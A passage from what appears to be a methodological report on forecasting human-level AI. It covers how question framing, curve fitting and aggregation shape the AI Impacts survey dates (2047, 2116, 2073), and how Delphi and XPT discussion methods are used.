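Mythos Preview could reasonably be called AGI already under the loose definition used in the Cybernews poll of October 2026. A system can handle the poll's "wide range" of intellectual tasks and still fail at many others, although Playtech adds that the range had to include activities outside the system's original training.

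Whether "weakly general AI" has been achieved may depend on the Atari game. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reports a claim by Ethan Mollick, a management professor who writes about AI, that only the game remained in February 2026. But Metaculus requires one system to pass all four tests, and Mollick credited the other three to different OpenAI models: GPT-4.5 for conversation, GPT-3 for the ambiguous pronouns and GPT-4 for the SAT. A model as capable as Mythos Preview could probably match those three results, but it would still have to learn the game within the time limit.

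Mythos Preview falls short of LEAP's definition more clearly. Professionals often work on a single problem for days or weeks, and a system that fails one in five software tasks of about three hours is unlikely to outperform the best tenth of them in every office job. LEAP excludes physical work, so Mythos Preview's lack of a body doesn't matter here.

Mythos Preview could assemble a car, as the harder Metaculus question requires, only by controlling a capable robot. HLMI and FAOL concern what all machines can do between them, so other machines could do the manual work. But in 2026 no machine wires houses better and more cheaply than electricians do, so neither milestone has arrived, however good Mythos Preview is at programming.

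A better model could still meet one definition and fail another. Suppose a successor did all office work better than the best professionals but cost three times as much as employing them. It would meet LEAP's criteria for AGI, which allow up to five times the cost. HLMI and FAOL would still not have been reached, even if robots had mastered every manual job, because people would be cheaper for office work. If the price of running the model then fell by three-quarters, that obstacle would disappear without any change in the model's abilities.

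## How dates and probabilities are asked for

Organisers who ask the same kind of researcher about the same milestone in the same week can get dates 17 years apart, depending on what sort of number they ask for. They can name a year and ask for a probability, or name a probability and ask for a year, and they can take answers as percentages, as odds or in words. A framing effect is a change in the answers caused by such a choice, when the question is about the same thing or nearly so. Sarma and colleagues count these effects among the well-documented weaknesses of expert surveys.

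### Asking for a year or for a probability

Researchers can ask forecasters either how likely a milestone is to be reached within a given number of years (a fixed-years question) or how many years it will take for that probability to reach a given level, such as 50% (a fixed-probabilities question). The choice should make no difference to a forecaster who has a full curve of probability over time in mind, since both answers are points on that curve.

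AI Impacts checks this by assigning the formats at random. In 2023, half of the people asked about HLMI estimated its chance of arriving within 10, 20 and 40 years. The other half wrote down how many years it would take to reach a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. Each person kept the same format for the whole survey. Because chance decided who got which, any difference too large to be luck must come from the format. Adamczewski tabulated the raw median answers:

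| Milestone | Fixed probabilities: years until a 10%, 50% and 90% chance | Fixed years: probability within each period |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 5, 20 and 50 years | 10% in 10 years, 30% in 20, 50% in 40 |
| FAOL | 40, 70 and 100 years | 0% in 10 years, 2% in 20, 10% in 50 |

Asking respondents for probabilities instead of years doubled the forecast time until HLMI at both the 10% and 50% points. Those who had to name a year typically put a 10% chance of HLMI 5 years away and a 50% chance 20 years away. Those who had to give a probability typically said 30% for 20 years, and their median reached 10% at 10 years and 50% at 40 years.

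The doubling remained when Grace and colleagues turned the answers into combined curves. The 875 people given fixed probabilities put a 50% chance on HLMI within 17 years, or by 2040, while the 837 given fixed years put the same chance on it within 34 years, or by 2057. The published date of 2047 combines the two groups. The gap between the formats is larger than the 13-year shift between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which was the main result of the 2023 survey. That shift was still real, since even the 34-year wait was shorter than the 37 years that the two groups combined gave in 2022.

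For FAOL the gap looks even larger, but it is harder to measure. People who named a year put a 50% chance at 70 years. Among people who gave probabilities for set periods, the median was only 10% at 50 years, the last period in the question, so the answers don't show when it would have reached 50%. A straight line through the last two medians reaches 50% at 200 years, but two points are weak support for extending a line that far. The formats differ much less on when the chance reaches 10%, which was 40 years for people who named a year and 50 for those who gave probabilities.

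The effect also appears for nearer milestones. In the half of the sample given fixed years, the median respondent gave a 50% chance that machines could do a retail salesperson's job by 2043. In the half given fixed probabilities, about 85% of respondents expected the chance to reach 50% by that year or earlier.

The result has recurred in every survey that tested for it. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues found it in all the prediction questions of the 2016 survey and in their pilot studies (*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 2017). Their regression implies that asking with fixed probabilities shortened the forecast wait for HLMI by about 29%, though the estimate was only just statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues estimated a 57% reduction in the 2019 survey. When they analysed personal characteristics and survey features together, question format was the only significant predictor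 of the date a researcher gave.

### Why the formats disagree

AI Impacts designed its surveys to measure this gap rather than explain it, but the raw answers provide some evidence about each of several plausible explanations.

People who are unsure may drift towards the middle of the percentage scale, lowering high probabilities and raising low ones. This would make near milestones look later and distant milestones look earlier. The retail job fits this account, but FAOL doesn't. Interpolating between the fixed-probabilities medians gives FAOL a chance of about 23% within 50 years, whereas people asked directly about 50 years gave 10%. Drift towards the middle should have made their answer the higher of the two. Many respondents were also willing to use the end of the scale, with more than a quarter giving a 100% chance that the retail job would be automatable by 2073.

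The wording of a fixed-probabilities question may also suggest that the milestone is bound to arrive. Asking when it will be 90% likely implies that there is such a year, and a doubter has to write "never" where a number is expected. Grace and colleagues recorded "never" as 100 million years, and the mean answer for a 90% chance of FAOL was about a million years, so at most about 1% of that group can have written "never". In the fixed-years format, a doubter can enter zero, and at least 15% gave FAOL no chance at all within 50 years. A zero chance within 50 years isn't equivalent to "never", since someone might expect FAOL in the 22nd century. Still, the contrast suggests that fixed probabilities lead people to give dates when they would otherwise have expressed doubt. This explanation works less well for HLMI, because far fewer people gave it a zero chance over the longest period.

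Another possibility is anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first number that comes to mind. The fixed-probabilities question mentions a "small chance (10%)" along with the even and high chances. People can easily imagine a small chance of almost anything within a few years, and the median answer for a 10% chance of HLMI was five years. Respondents who start from an early date like that may not move far enough from it when they choose dates for the higher probabilities. Asking a random half of the group for the 90% year first would test this.

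Some of the effect probably comes from misreading. The chance of a milestone within 20 years includes the chance within 10, so the probabilities should never fall as the period gets longer. Grace and colleagues discarded 555 answers from about 200 people because the probabilities did fall. These respondents may have taken "within 20 years" to mean "between 10 and 20 years from now". Others could have made the same mistake without anyone noticing. For example, someone who sees a 10% chance in the first decade, 20% in the second and 30% in the following 20 years should answer 10%, 30% and 60%. If they enter 10%, 20% and 30% instead, their answers look valid but make HLMI seem much further away. The people whose answers were discarded made up about 7% of respondents, or 15% of the fixed-years half if they were all in it. Hidden misreadings would have to be far more common than that to double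 the forecast wait for HLMI on their own.

### Why neither format is the right one

The 2016 survey team treated the two formats as logically equivalent and averaged their results, because earlier research had documented the difference without establishing which format is more accurate. Convention didn't favor either format, since other surveys about HLMI had used fixed probabilities, while psychologists who study forecasting had used fixed years.

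The obvious way to compare the two formats is by accuracy, but this isn't yet possible for HLMI, which has not arrived. AI Impacts also used both formats for 39 narrower tasks, and an analyst could score the formats on the tasks AI can now do. But a format that produces earlier dates will score well whenever progress is fast, even if it is no better at eliciting what people know, and a few years of fast progress aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

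Experts may also have no settled belief for a question's format to distort. Adamczewski raises the possibility that their opinion on these questions is "undefined or unstable". This is plausible, since few respondents had thought a great deal about the timing of HLMI. Someone without a prepared view has to form one in a minute or two, with little to draw on besides the numbers in the question. On this interpretation, 2040 and 2057 are both honest answers, and the gap between them is a rough measure of how little respondents have thought about the question.

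### Percentages, odds and categories

The answer format matters most when the probability is very small. In a survey published by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2023, college graduates estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100. Their median was 5% when they answered in percentages, but 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing the odds of some unlikely events, such as being struck by lightning.

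The form of the answer and the examples both changed, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed. Both could plausibly have a large effect. A person who thinks extinction is very unlikely may write 1% or 5% because whole numbers feel natural in a percentage box, and few people would think of typing 0.00001. The examples make tiny probabilities easier to express, but they may also lead respondents to put extinction in the same class as lightning strikes. Examples covering the whole range, including some fairly common misfortunes, would steer them less.

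Grace and colleagues think something similar might happen with AI researchers, though probably to a smaller extent because of their quantitative training. That would complicate comparisons between expert groups. In the XPT, the AI experts' median probability of extinction caused by AI was about eight times the superforecasters', a small difference next to a factor of 750,000. The effect should matter much less for milestones with a probability of 20% or 60%, since people have everyday experience with chances of that size.

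In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts tested milder changes by giving each respondent one of three questions about extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. All respondents also divided 100% probability among five possible long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), from extremely good to extremely bad.

| What respondents estimated | Median | Mean | Share answering 10% or more |
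|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Chance that human inability to control AI causes it | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Chance that AI advances cause it within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| "Extremely bad" outcome of HLMI, as one of five shares of 100% | 5% | 9% | 38% |

Extinction caused by losing control of AI is one kind of extinction caused by AI advances, so it can't be the more probable of the two. Respondents nevertheless gave it a higher probability. Naming a cause probably helps people imagine the event, and events that are easy to imagine seem more likely. The median was twice as high, at 10% rather than 5%, but the mean was only a fifth higher. The median exaggerates the inconsistency because answers cluster at round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can move it from 5% to 10%.

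The larger difference is between the direct questions and the one that asked respondents to divide 100% among five outcomes. The mean for an extremely bad outcome was a little over half the mean for extinction or disempowerment in the first question, even though the five-outcome question assumed that HLMI would exist, which should raise the risk if anything. When people divide 100% among five outcomes, every point they give to disaster comes out of another outcome, a trade-off that a question about disaster alone doesn't involve.

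Some changes of wording have no detectable effect on answers. AI Impacts gave half of the respondents an extra example of AI safety research, about reducing bias in AI models, before asking how much society should prioritise such research. The two groups' answers were statistically indistinguishable.

### Words and brackets

Surveys can also let people choose a phrase such as "unlikely", as the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence did in 2025. Phrases are quick to choose and don't require more precision than people have. But one respondent may use "unlikely" to mean 5% and another to mean 35%, and nobody can tell from their answers who meant which.

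Printing numerical ranges beside words such as "likely" helps, but the words can still mislead. AI Impacts used two such scales in its 2023 survey. On the scale for whether AI could explain its decisions in 2028, "likely" meant 60–90%. On the scale for the argument that AI would rapidly accelerate its own progress, "likely" meant 61–80% and "quite likely" meant 81–100%. Many English speakers would put "quite likely" below "likely", so respondents who ignored the ranges could have chosen a lower bracket than they intended.

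Brackets lose the most information at the ends. The lowest bracket on that second scale ran from 0 to 20%, so someone who saw a 1-in-1,000 chance gave the same answer as someone who saw an 18% chance. The brackets may also suggest what a normal answer looks like. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* lists brackets as one possible reason its Harvard audience gave a mean of 50.5% for extinction or disempowerment, compared with 16.2% among AI researchers who typed in their own numbers. Self-selection and the different wording make it impossible to isolate the effect of the brackets.

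### Baselines and question order

Organisers often give forecasters the current value of a quantity as a baseline for predicting its future value, and an error in the baseline can carry over into the forecasts. LEAP's question about AI at work used a baseline of 2% for the share of US work hours assisted by generative AI, a figure later revised to 4.1%. The median expert's forecast for 2030 was 18%.

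How much the error mattered depends on how the experts reasoned:

- An expert who expected use to grow ninefold, from 2% to 18%, would have said about 37% with the revised baseline.
- An expert who expected a rise of 16 percentage points would have said about 20%.
- An expert who judged directly what share of work AI could assist in 2030 would still have said 18%.

Since every expert apparently saw the same baseline, the answers can't show which kind of reasoning was most common. Withholding the baseline from half the panel would help measure its influence, but those panellists would then be guessing at the present as well as the future. Previous forecasts can also act as baselines for respondents who look up the results of earlier rounds.

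Earlier questions can influence the answers to later ones, because people try to stay consistent with what they have just said and because a question brings to mind considerations they might otherwise have overlooked. The AI Impacts respondents who forecast FAOL had just dated the automation of several occupations, which may be one reason they gave FAOL a late date. AI Impacts also made some changes to the order and flow of its questions between 2022 and 2023, so part of the change in the answers, probably a small part, may not reflect changes in opinion. Organisers can detect order effects by shuffling the questions at random, provided that none of them depends on an earlier one.

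### Asking for a range

A quantile question asks for several values of an uncertain quantity, usually the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. The 25th percentile is the value that the forecaster thinks the outcome has a 25% chance of falling below. Suppose two people forecast the share of US rideshare trips that driverless cars will make in 2030 (the numbers are invented):

| | 25th percentile | 50th percentile | 75th percentile |
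|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 17% | 20% | 23% |
| Forecaster B | 5% | 20% | 50% |

Forecaster A is fairly confident, while forecaster B sees a one-in-four chance that driverless cars will make at least half of all trips. If each had given only one number, they would seem to agree, but a taxi company would plan differently depending on which of them it believed.

The three numbers also make it possible to test a forecaster's confidence. Each forecaster gives a 50% chance that the outcome will fall between the outer two values, so over many questions about half of the outcomes should fall in that range. If only a fifth do, the forecaster's ranges are too narrow, which single-number forecasts would not show.

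For a yes-or-no event, one probability expresses the forecaster's uncertainty, so quantiles add nothing. The quartiles of LEAP's forecasts about a Millennium Prize Problem, for example, show how the experts' probabilities differed, not any one expert's range.

A fixed-probabilities question is a quantile question whose answer is a date, so it may share the tendency towards early dates. The AGI dates that the Forecasting Research Institute reported from LEAP came from this type of question. If LEAP's panellists react to question formats as AI Impacts' respondents did, asking them for the probability of AGI by fixed years would have implied later dates.

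### Reducing the effects

Randomising the format, as AI Impacts does, shows how much the format affects the answers and keeps one arbitrary choice from determining the whole result. It doesn't make the average correct, because the equal split between formats is also a choice. Giving more respondents the fixed-years format would have produced a later date than 2047. Adamczewski argues that the formats must be combined to get a usable result, but that the separate results should also be available. For HLMI, printing 2040 and 2057 next to 2047 would take one line and give readers a better sense of the uncertainty than the narrow statistical band around the average does.

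Randomisation is more helpful for tracking change. If a format moves everyone's dates by a similar proportion in each survey, comparing only answers given in that format largely removes the problem. Grace and colleagues compared the 2022 and 2023 surveys this way, using only the fixed-probabilities answers. The typical date for an even chance of HLMI moved about 12 years earlier, with a margin of error from roughly 8 to 17 years. A difference in question format can't explain this shift, because both sets of answers used the same one.

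Organisers could also show respondents the curve their answers imply. AI Impacts' respondents typed numbers into text boxes and never saw the curves that the researchers later fitted to them. Someone who had entered 10%, 30% and 50% might be surprised by how much probability this leaves for the period after 40 years, and might revise the answer. But showing the curve would make the survey longer, and respondents may accept a smooth curve because it looks authoritative, even if they have no opinion about most of the years it covers.

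It is easier to check answers for consistency. A survey program could flag probabilities that fall at later dates as soon as someone enters them, so the respondent could correct a misreading. Otherwise, analysts can only delete the answers. A more ambitious check would ask each person about the same milestone in both formats. Someone who said there was an even chance of HLMI within 20 years when asked for a number of years, but then gave it 30% when asked for a probability, would have to decide which answer to keep. AI Impacts can't run this check with its current design, because it gives each person only one format to avoid confusion. Respondents may also copy their first answer into the second, and consistent forecasts can still be wrong.

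Training in probability might help people notice such conflicts, and a standing panel has more time for it than a one-off survey. Technical education alone is not enough, since machine learning researchers routinely work with probability distributions and their dates still doubled when the question changed. Panels can also run experiments by asking the same people different versions of a question months apart. One of LEAP's researchers said in late 2025 that the panel was testing framing and would publish more about it.

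## How many answers become one headline date

The people who forecast HLMI in the 2023 AI Impacts survey gave about 5,100 pairs of a year and a probability in total. Grace and colleagues drew a curve for each person, then averaged the curves to get a single year, 2047.

Adamczewski thinks reporting the raw answers can be better than fitting curves when a reader cares about only one question in one format. But raw answers cover only the years in the question. The fixed-years questions about HLMI and FAOL don't cover all the same years, and each new survey counts from its own date, so "within 20 years" means a different calendar year each time. Without curves, an analyst also can't combine answers from people who named years with answers from people who gave probabilities.

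### Fitting a curve to three points

For each respondent, Grace and colleagues used a gamma distribution, a family of smooth curves for quantities that can't be negative, such as waiting times. Two numbers pick out one member of the family, a shape k and a scale θ. The probability density at t years is

f(t) = t^(k−1) · e^(−t/θ) / (Γ(k) · θ^k)

where Γ(k) is a constant that makes the total probability 100%. The area under this curve up to year t is the chance that the milestone has arrived by then. Changing θ stretches the curve along the time axis, and changing k makes it more or less lopsided.

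A gamma curve has two adjustable numbers, so it can pass through any two of a person's points but usually not the third. Suppose someone gives the group's median answers for FAOL, which were 10% in 40 years, 50% in 70 and 90% in 100. A curve with a shape of about 6.5 and a scale of about 11 years passes through the first two points, but it reaches 90% after about 112 years instead of 100. No gamma curve fits all three points exactly, because every gamma curve takes longer to rise from 50% to 90% than from 10% to 50%, and this person allowed 30 years for each. The median answers for HLMI (5, 20 and 50 years) fit better. A gamma curve through the first two of those points reaches 90% at about 53 years.

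Since an exact match is usually impossible, a program searches for the curve with the smallest total miss, and the analyst has to decide how to measure a miss. The original analysis used squared error:

L = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the probability in the respondent's answer and qᵢ is the curve's value in the same year. Adamczewski argues for log loss instead:

L = −Σ [pᵢ ln qᵢ + (1 − pᵢ) ln(1 − qᵢ)]

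The two measures differ most near 0% and 100%. One respondent thought the milestone was 90% likely within 150 years, and the fitted gamma curve gave 99.98%. By squared error, this is about as bad as turning a 50% into a 60%, but the curve almost eliminated the respondent's 10% chance of a longer wait. Adamczewski calculates that the odds changed by a factor of 777, which takes them from 9 to 1 to about 7,000 to 1. Log loss penalises this miss more than 25 times as heavily as the one from 50% to 60%, so a program using it would produce small misses on all three points rather than one this large.

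He found extremely poor fits for more than 15% of the answers he examined. In the worst cases, the curve went exactly through two points but was far from the third, which was always the 10% or the 90% point. The original fits are therefore unreliable for studying early or late arrival with individual curves.

The combined curve is much less sensitive. It hardly moved when Adamczewski tried log loss, two other standard families and a set of flexible curves that pass through all three points. This is probably because most of the original fits were acceptable, although he writes that he doesn't fully understand why the effect is so small. His method for drawing the flexible curves is proprietary, but he has published the fitted curves so others can check the results.

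Even a curve that fits the answers perfectly is a guess beyond the last one. The fixed-years question about FAOL stopped at 50 years, or 2073, where the average answer was about 25%, but the published FAOL date is 2116, 43 years later. So for the half of the sample given this question, the relevant part of the curve comes from the type of curve chosen, not from anything the respondent wrote. Several types of smooth curve extend the answers in similar ways, but respondents might not have agreed with any of them.

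### Combining the curves

An analyst can combine either the probabilities that individual experts' curves give for a chosen year or the years in which those curves reach a chosen probability.

Averaging the years doesn't work. Among people who named a year for a 90% chance of HLMI, the median answer was 50 years and the mean was about 457,000. With "never" counted as 100 million years, four such answers among the group's 875 people are enough to account for the entire mean.

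Grace and colleagues therefore averaged the probabilities. If Fᵢ(t) is person i's probability of arrival by year t, the combined curve for n people is

F(t) = (1/n) Σ Fᵢ(t)

Averaging is reasonable if every respondent seems equally likely to be right, but it also lets a minority with strong views have a large effect. In the fixed-years half, the mean probability of HLMI within ten years was 18.3% and the median was 10%. At least 15% of these respondents gave a probability of 50% or more, and their answers contributed at least 7.5 of the 18.3 percentage points. The early part of the published curve, including its 10% chance of HLMI by 2027, depends heavily on them.

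A mean hardly changes when someone says 0.1% instead of 1%, so people who give very low probabilities have much less influence on it. The geometric mean of odds changes more. To calculate it, the analyst converts each probability p into odds, p / (1 − p), multiplies the n odds together, takes the nth root and converts the result back into a probability. The first two rows of the table are Adamczewski's example, and the last two add an invented third forecaster who says 60%.

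| Individual forecasts | Mean of probabilities | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, 10% | 5.5% | 5.5% | 3.2% |
| 0.1%, 10% | 5.05% | 5.05% | 1.0% |
| 1%, 10%, 60% | 23.7% | 10% | 10.6% |
| 0.1%, 10%, 60% | 23.4% | 10% | 5.2% |

The geometric mean suits a group whose members have good reasons for saying 0.1% rather than 1%. If someone says 0.1% only because they are overconfident, the geometric mean gives them far too much influence.

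The method fails on the AI Impacts data because many respondents answered 0% or 100%, and a single 0% pulls the combined probability to 0% regardless of the other answers. An analyst can avoid this by replacing extreme answers with milder ones, such as treating everything below 1% as 1%, but the result then depends largely on the cut-off. Adamczewski found that cut-offs of roughly 10% and 90% reproduce the ordinary mean, so averaging probabilities in effect ignores how far an answer goes beyond those limits. He considers that too severe, since half of the respondents had to name a year for exactly those two probabilities.

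The median avoids both problems, and it gives the same curve whether the analyst combines probabilities or years. Each curve only rises, so a curve that passes above a point on the chart also passes to the left of it. If half the curves pass above a point, half also pass to its left. Adamczewski chose the median for this convenience and doesn't claim it is more accurate.

The median can be unstable when a group splits into two camps, as respondents did over whether FAOL would arrive by 2080 and by 2100. If 51 people out of 100 say 1% and 49 say 99%, the median is 1%. If two people then change sides, it jumps to 99%, while the mean only rises from 49% to 51%. The mean is steadier here, but it matches nobody's answer. The median also jumps, though by less, when answers cluster at round numbers. In the general question about AI causing human extinction or similar disempowerment, the median doubled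 from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, while the mean rose only from 16.2% to the 18.3% that Portfolio reports.

Medians can also fail to add up to 100%. Suppose three experts divide 100% among three scenarios, each giving 80% to a different one and 10% to each of the other two. The median for every scenario is 10%, which leaves 70% unassigned. LEAP's researchers therefore report means for questions like this, although they use medians for most others.

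### The 2024 reanalysis

In his December 2024 reanalysis of the 2023 survey, Adamczewski pooled the HLMI and FAOL answers, took the median and used his flexible curves. More people had forecast HLMI than FAOL, so he resampled the FAOL answers to give the two milestones equal weight. The table compares his dates with those he got with the original method.

| Combined forecast | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
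|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL pooled, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

Adamczewski's 50% year for FAOL is slightly earlier than the published 2116. Small discrepancies like this are common in the series. The 2022 survey's HLMI date first appeared as 2059, and Grace and colleagues changed it to 2060 after minor corrections to the code and data cleaning. The original analysis relied on program files that someone had to run by hand in an undocumented order. He replaced them with open-source code that anyone can run.

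The pooled forecast reaches 80% in 2103, earlier than either forecast it combines. Pooling alone can't explain this, because an average of the HLMI and FAOL curves would reach 80% somewhere between 2110 and 2843. Since the curve family has little effect, the earlier date must come mainly from using the median instead of the mean. For each milestone he plotted, the median curve starts below the mean curve and ends above it, so it puts less probability on both very early and very late arrival. The result looks more confident, with its 20% and 80% dates 55 years apart, compared with 79 for HLMI and 792 for FAOL under the original method.

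Adamczewski also rated how much each change mattered and how sure he was that it was an improvement.

| Change | Effect | Confidence that it is an improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Showing the range of individual forecasts | High, on how people understand the result | Very high |
| Pooling HLMI and FAOL | High, on how people understand the result | Moderate |
| Median instead of mean | High, on the numbers | Very low |
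| Flexible curves instead of gamma | Minimal, on the numbers | High |

He is confident about the better curves, but they barely affect the dates. The median affects them a lot, and he has almost no confidence in it. Both 2047 and 2073 are therefore defensible summaries of the same replies, and it would be a mistake to treat 2073 as a correction of 2047.

In *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, AI Impacts recommended the new report to anyone interested in analysing expert estimates. It also planned to use the new code for later surveys. But when the 2023 results appeared in a journal in October 2025, Grace and colleagues still averaged gamma curves and gave separate dates for HLMI and FAOL.

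### Uncertainty within experts and disagreement between them

A combined curve hides disagreement, so Adamczewski's preferred chart also shades the area covering the middle half of the individual curves. For automation of all tasks or occupations, this area spans probabilities of 1% to 60% by 2048 and 25% to 100% by 2103. He would have liked to include more people, but an area covering 95% of the curves fills almost the entire chart.

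*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* puts a number on each source of variation. From the three percentiles that LEAP's members give for most numerical questions, the researchers can estimate a whole distribution for each person and pool them. Statisticians usually split the spread of such a pool like this:

total variance = average of the individual variances + variance of the individual means

Suppose one expert's forecast for some share in 2030 has a mean of 10% and another's has a mean of 20%, each with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The average individual variance is 5² = 25. The two means each lie 5 points from their midpoint, so the variance between them is also 25. Half of the total variance therefore comes from the experts' individual uncertainty and half from their disagreement.

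LEAP's actual result is close to this. Across all the questions that let panellists express uncertainty, 49% of the variation came from uncertainty within individual forecasts and 51% from disagreement between forecasters. The exact split depends on the shape assumed for each person's distribution, since three percentiles don't determine that shape. Neither figure includes errors common to all the experts.

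The spread of the experts' central forecasts and the range within a typical expert's forecast therefore each show only about half of the variation. In LEAP's forecasts about new drugs, for example, the experts disagreed widely. A quarter expected most of the 2040 sales revenue from newly approved US drugs to come from drugs discovered with AI, while another quarter expected less than 10%. Individual experts' forecasts of the share of work hours that generative AI will assist in 2030 also typically had wide ranges. The median expert's central forecast was 18%, with a one-in-four chance that the share would be below 9%.

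AI researchers may not realise how much they disagree. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 671 people rated how much their views on when HLMI would exist differed from the typical AI researcher's. 44% answered "not much", 46% "a moderate amount" and only 10% "a lot". Yet 15% of respondents put the date by which HLMI would be 50% likely no more than 7 years away, and another 15% put it at least 50 years away. Some of these people must either misjudge their colleagues' opinions or consider several decades a moderate difference.

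### What reaches the reader

The band around the average on AI Impacts' charts is a 95% bootstrap confidence interval. To calculate it, an analyst draws a random sample from the actual respondents, allowing the same person to appear more than once, and recalculates the average curve. The analyst repeats this many times, and the band covers the middle 95% of the resulting averages.

Quadrupling the number of respondents roughly halves the width of the confidence band, even if opinions remain just as spread out. In 2023, 837 people gave a probability that HLMI would arrive within 20 years, and the mean was 34.7%. If their answers had a standard deviation of about 30 percentage points, the 95% interval for that mean would extend about 2 points either side, but the middle 70% of their answers ranged from 4% to 75%. A reader who mistakes this narrow band for the range of expert opinion will think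 that experts nearly all agree. Adamczewski suspects that some casual readers have made this mistake, though nobody seems to have measured how many.

Other authors seem to report mainly the HLMI date, as six of the seven relevant articles in Adamczewski's small sample did. One of the six was about AI and real interest rates, where it matters a great deal whether automation is expected around 2047 or 2116. The sample came from the first two pages of Google Scholar results, so the true proportion could be quite different. The sample also doesn't show that authors chose the date that suited their argument. Grace and colleagues put HLMI before FAOL in their abstract, and some authors may have copied the first date they read.

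Journalists seem to follow the same order but leave out less. VentureBeat based its headline on a 50% chance that AI would beat humans at all tasks in 20 years and covered FAOL further down. Vive USA's *¿Cuándo la IA superará a los humanos?* introduced 2047 as the date that 2,778 researchers had calculated, although only 1,714 of them had answered the question about HLMI. Vive USA also promised in its headline to give the year in which AI would "take control", then explained in the article that the survey hadn't predicted this. The article included the 2116 date for all occupations. Three or four articles are too few to compare the press with academic authors, but they show that writers can report the first date without leaving out the second.

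A headline that gives only 2047 also leaves out how wide the HLMI curve is. Under the original method, the curve gives a 20% chance of arrival by 2031 and a 20% chance of arrival after 2110. Adamczewski recommends giving two points on the curve whenever possible. He suggests saying that experts think full automation is unlikely (20%) to be feasible by 2048 but will probably (80%) be feasible by 2103.

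He also offers a shorter version for when space is very tight, saying that full automation will most likely become feasible between 2048 and 2103. This version is too short, because it omits the one-in-five chance of an earlier date, and readers may take "most likely" to mean much more than the 60% chance the forecast gives that period.

Readers may also not notice how old the answers are. The results of the 2023 survey came out as a preprint within three months, but in October 2025 AI Impacts still described the results of its December 2024 survey as "coming soon". When it published the new HLMI date of 2042, the answers were 21 months old and had been given well before METR tested Claude Mythos Preview.

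The HLMI date moved five years earlier in the 14 months between the previous two surveys. If opinion had kept moving at the same speed, the date would have moved another seven or eight years earlier by September 2026, to around 2034 or 2035. This is only an illustration, since the date barely moved between 2016 and 2022. Still, the survey doesn't support presenting 2042 as what researchers think now.

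### One pooled date or two separate ones

Adamczewski argues for pooling HLMI and FAOL partly because he thinks most readers will remember one number whatever the researchers do. If the researchers don't provide it, readers will pick the date that fits what they already believe, or the one everybody else quotes. He also regards the two questions as different framings of the same one. AI Impacts already combines the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers despite the large difference between them, so it can't object to pooling in principle.

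This last point is weaker than it looks, because HLMI and FAOL may not be the same event, at least as respondents understood them. The fixed-years and fixed-probabilities questions are certainly about the same event, since they share one definition and one set of assumptions. But a pooled forecast mixes HLMI answers, given on the assumption that science continues undisrupted, with FAOL answers given without that assumption. The equal weighting is also arbitrary, since there is no particular reason to give each milestone half the weight except that there are two of them.

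Pooling would also hide some of the surveys' findings, including how much the answers differ between versions of a question. Between 2016 and 2022 the two dates moved in opposite directions, and in a single series these changes would have partly cancelled out. AI Impacts keeps all versions of its questions and draws attention to the differences in the answers.

A pooled range is better than the HLMI date alone, because it takes account of the much more sceptical answers about occupations. Giving the dates separately is more useful still if there is room for a second sentence, because each comes from a question that respondents actually answered. Portfolio's report on the latest survey gave both dates and mentioned that the gap between them is hard to explain.

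## How discussion and scoring are used to improve forecasts

Organisers can try to improve individual forecasts before averaging them, by letting forecasters read each other's arguments or by rewarding accuracy. Rewards are easy to arrange for questions whose answers will be known within a year or two, but few questions about human-level AI can be answered that soon.

### Revising in anonymous rounds

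Researchers at RAND developed the Delphi method in the 1950s as a way to get the benefits of group discussion without letting the most senior or most talkative members dominate. A Delphi study usually has these steps:

1. A facilitator sends every expert the same questions, and the experts answer separately and give their reasons.
2. The facilitator summarises the answers and the main arguments without naming anyone.
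3. The experts read the summary and answer again. Those who stay far from the rest explain why.
4. The facilitator repeats the last two steps for a fixed number of rounds or until the answers stop changing.

Suppose five experts predict that a milestone will be reached in 2032, 2035, 2040, 2060 and 2090 (the numbers are invented). The expert who said 2090 argues that robot hands wear out too quickly to replace manual workers. Two others hadn't considered this, and they change their forecasts from 2035 to 2045 and from 2040 to 2050. The expert who said 2090 reads that others expect better materials soon and changes to 2070. The median moves from 2040 to 2050, and the range shrinks from 58 years to 38. The answers are anonymous, so experts can change their minds without losing prestige.

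*Forecasting AI Progress: A Research Agenda* (2020) reports a Delphi study in which experts gave their views on which questions and methods AI forecasting researchers should prioritise, but did not forecast dates. One of the topics they ranked highest was how to check forecasts that events have only partly settled.

Agreement is useful when a group is setting priorities, but less so when it is estimating a date, because people may move towards the median only to avoid standing out. Agreement can also appear to grow without anyone changing their mind. For example, if the first-round answers span 58 years and the expert who gave the latest date, 2090, then drops out, the remaining answers might span only 28 years.

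Sarma and colleagues list dropout and long delays among the Delphi method's traditional limitations. They cite a review of 13 Delphi studies from 2014 to 2024 on the future of AI, covering subjects from health care to manufacturing. They also cite a newer version of the method in which generative AI helps to build the consensus. Using AI could shorten the wait between rounds, but a model that summarises the arguments also influences which of them the experts notice.

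### Rewarding people for persuading each other

In the XPT, participants argued with each other directly. From June to October 2022, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts forecast risks to humanity in four stages:

1. Everyone made forecasts alone.
2. Superforecasters joined teams of superforecasters and experts joined teams of experts. They discussed the questions and updated their forecasts.
3. The organisers merged the teams so that superforecasters and experts had to debate each other.
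4. Each mixed team read another team's summary of its arguments, and its members could update again.

The Forecasting Research Institute offered rewards for accurate forecasts on questions that would resolve soon, for correctly predicting what other participants believed, and for good explanations. These rewards gave participants a reason to understand the other side's arguments and answer them well.

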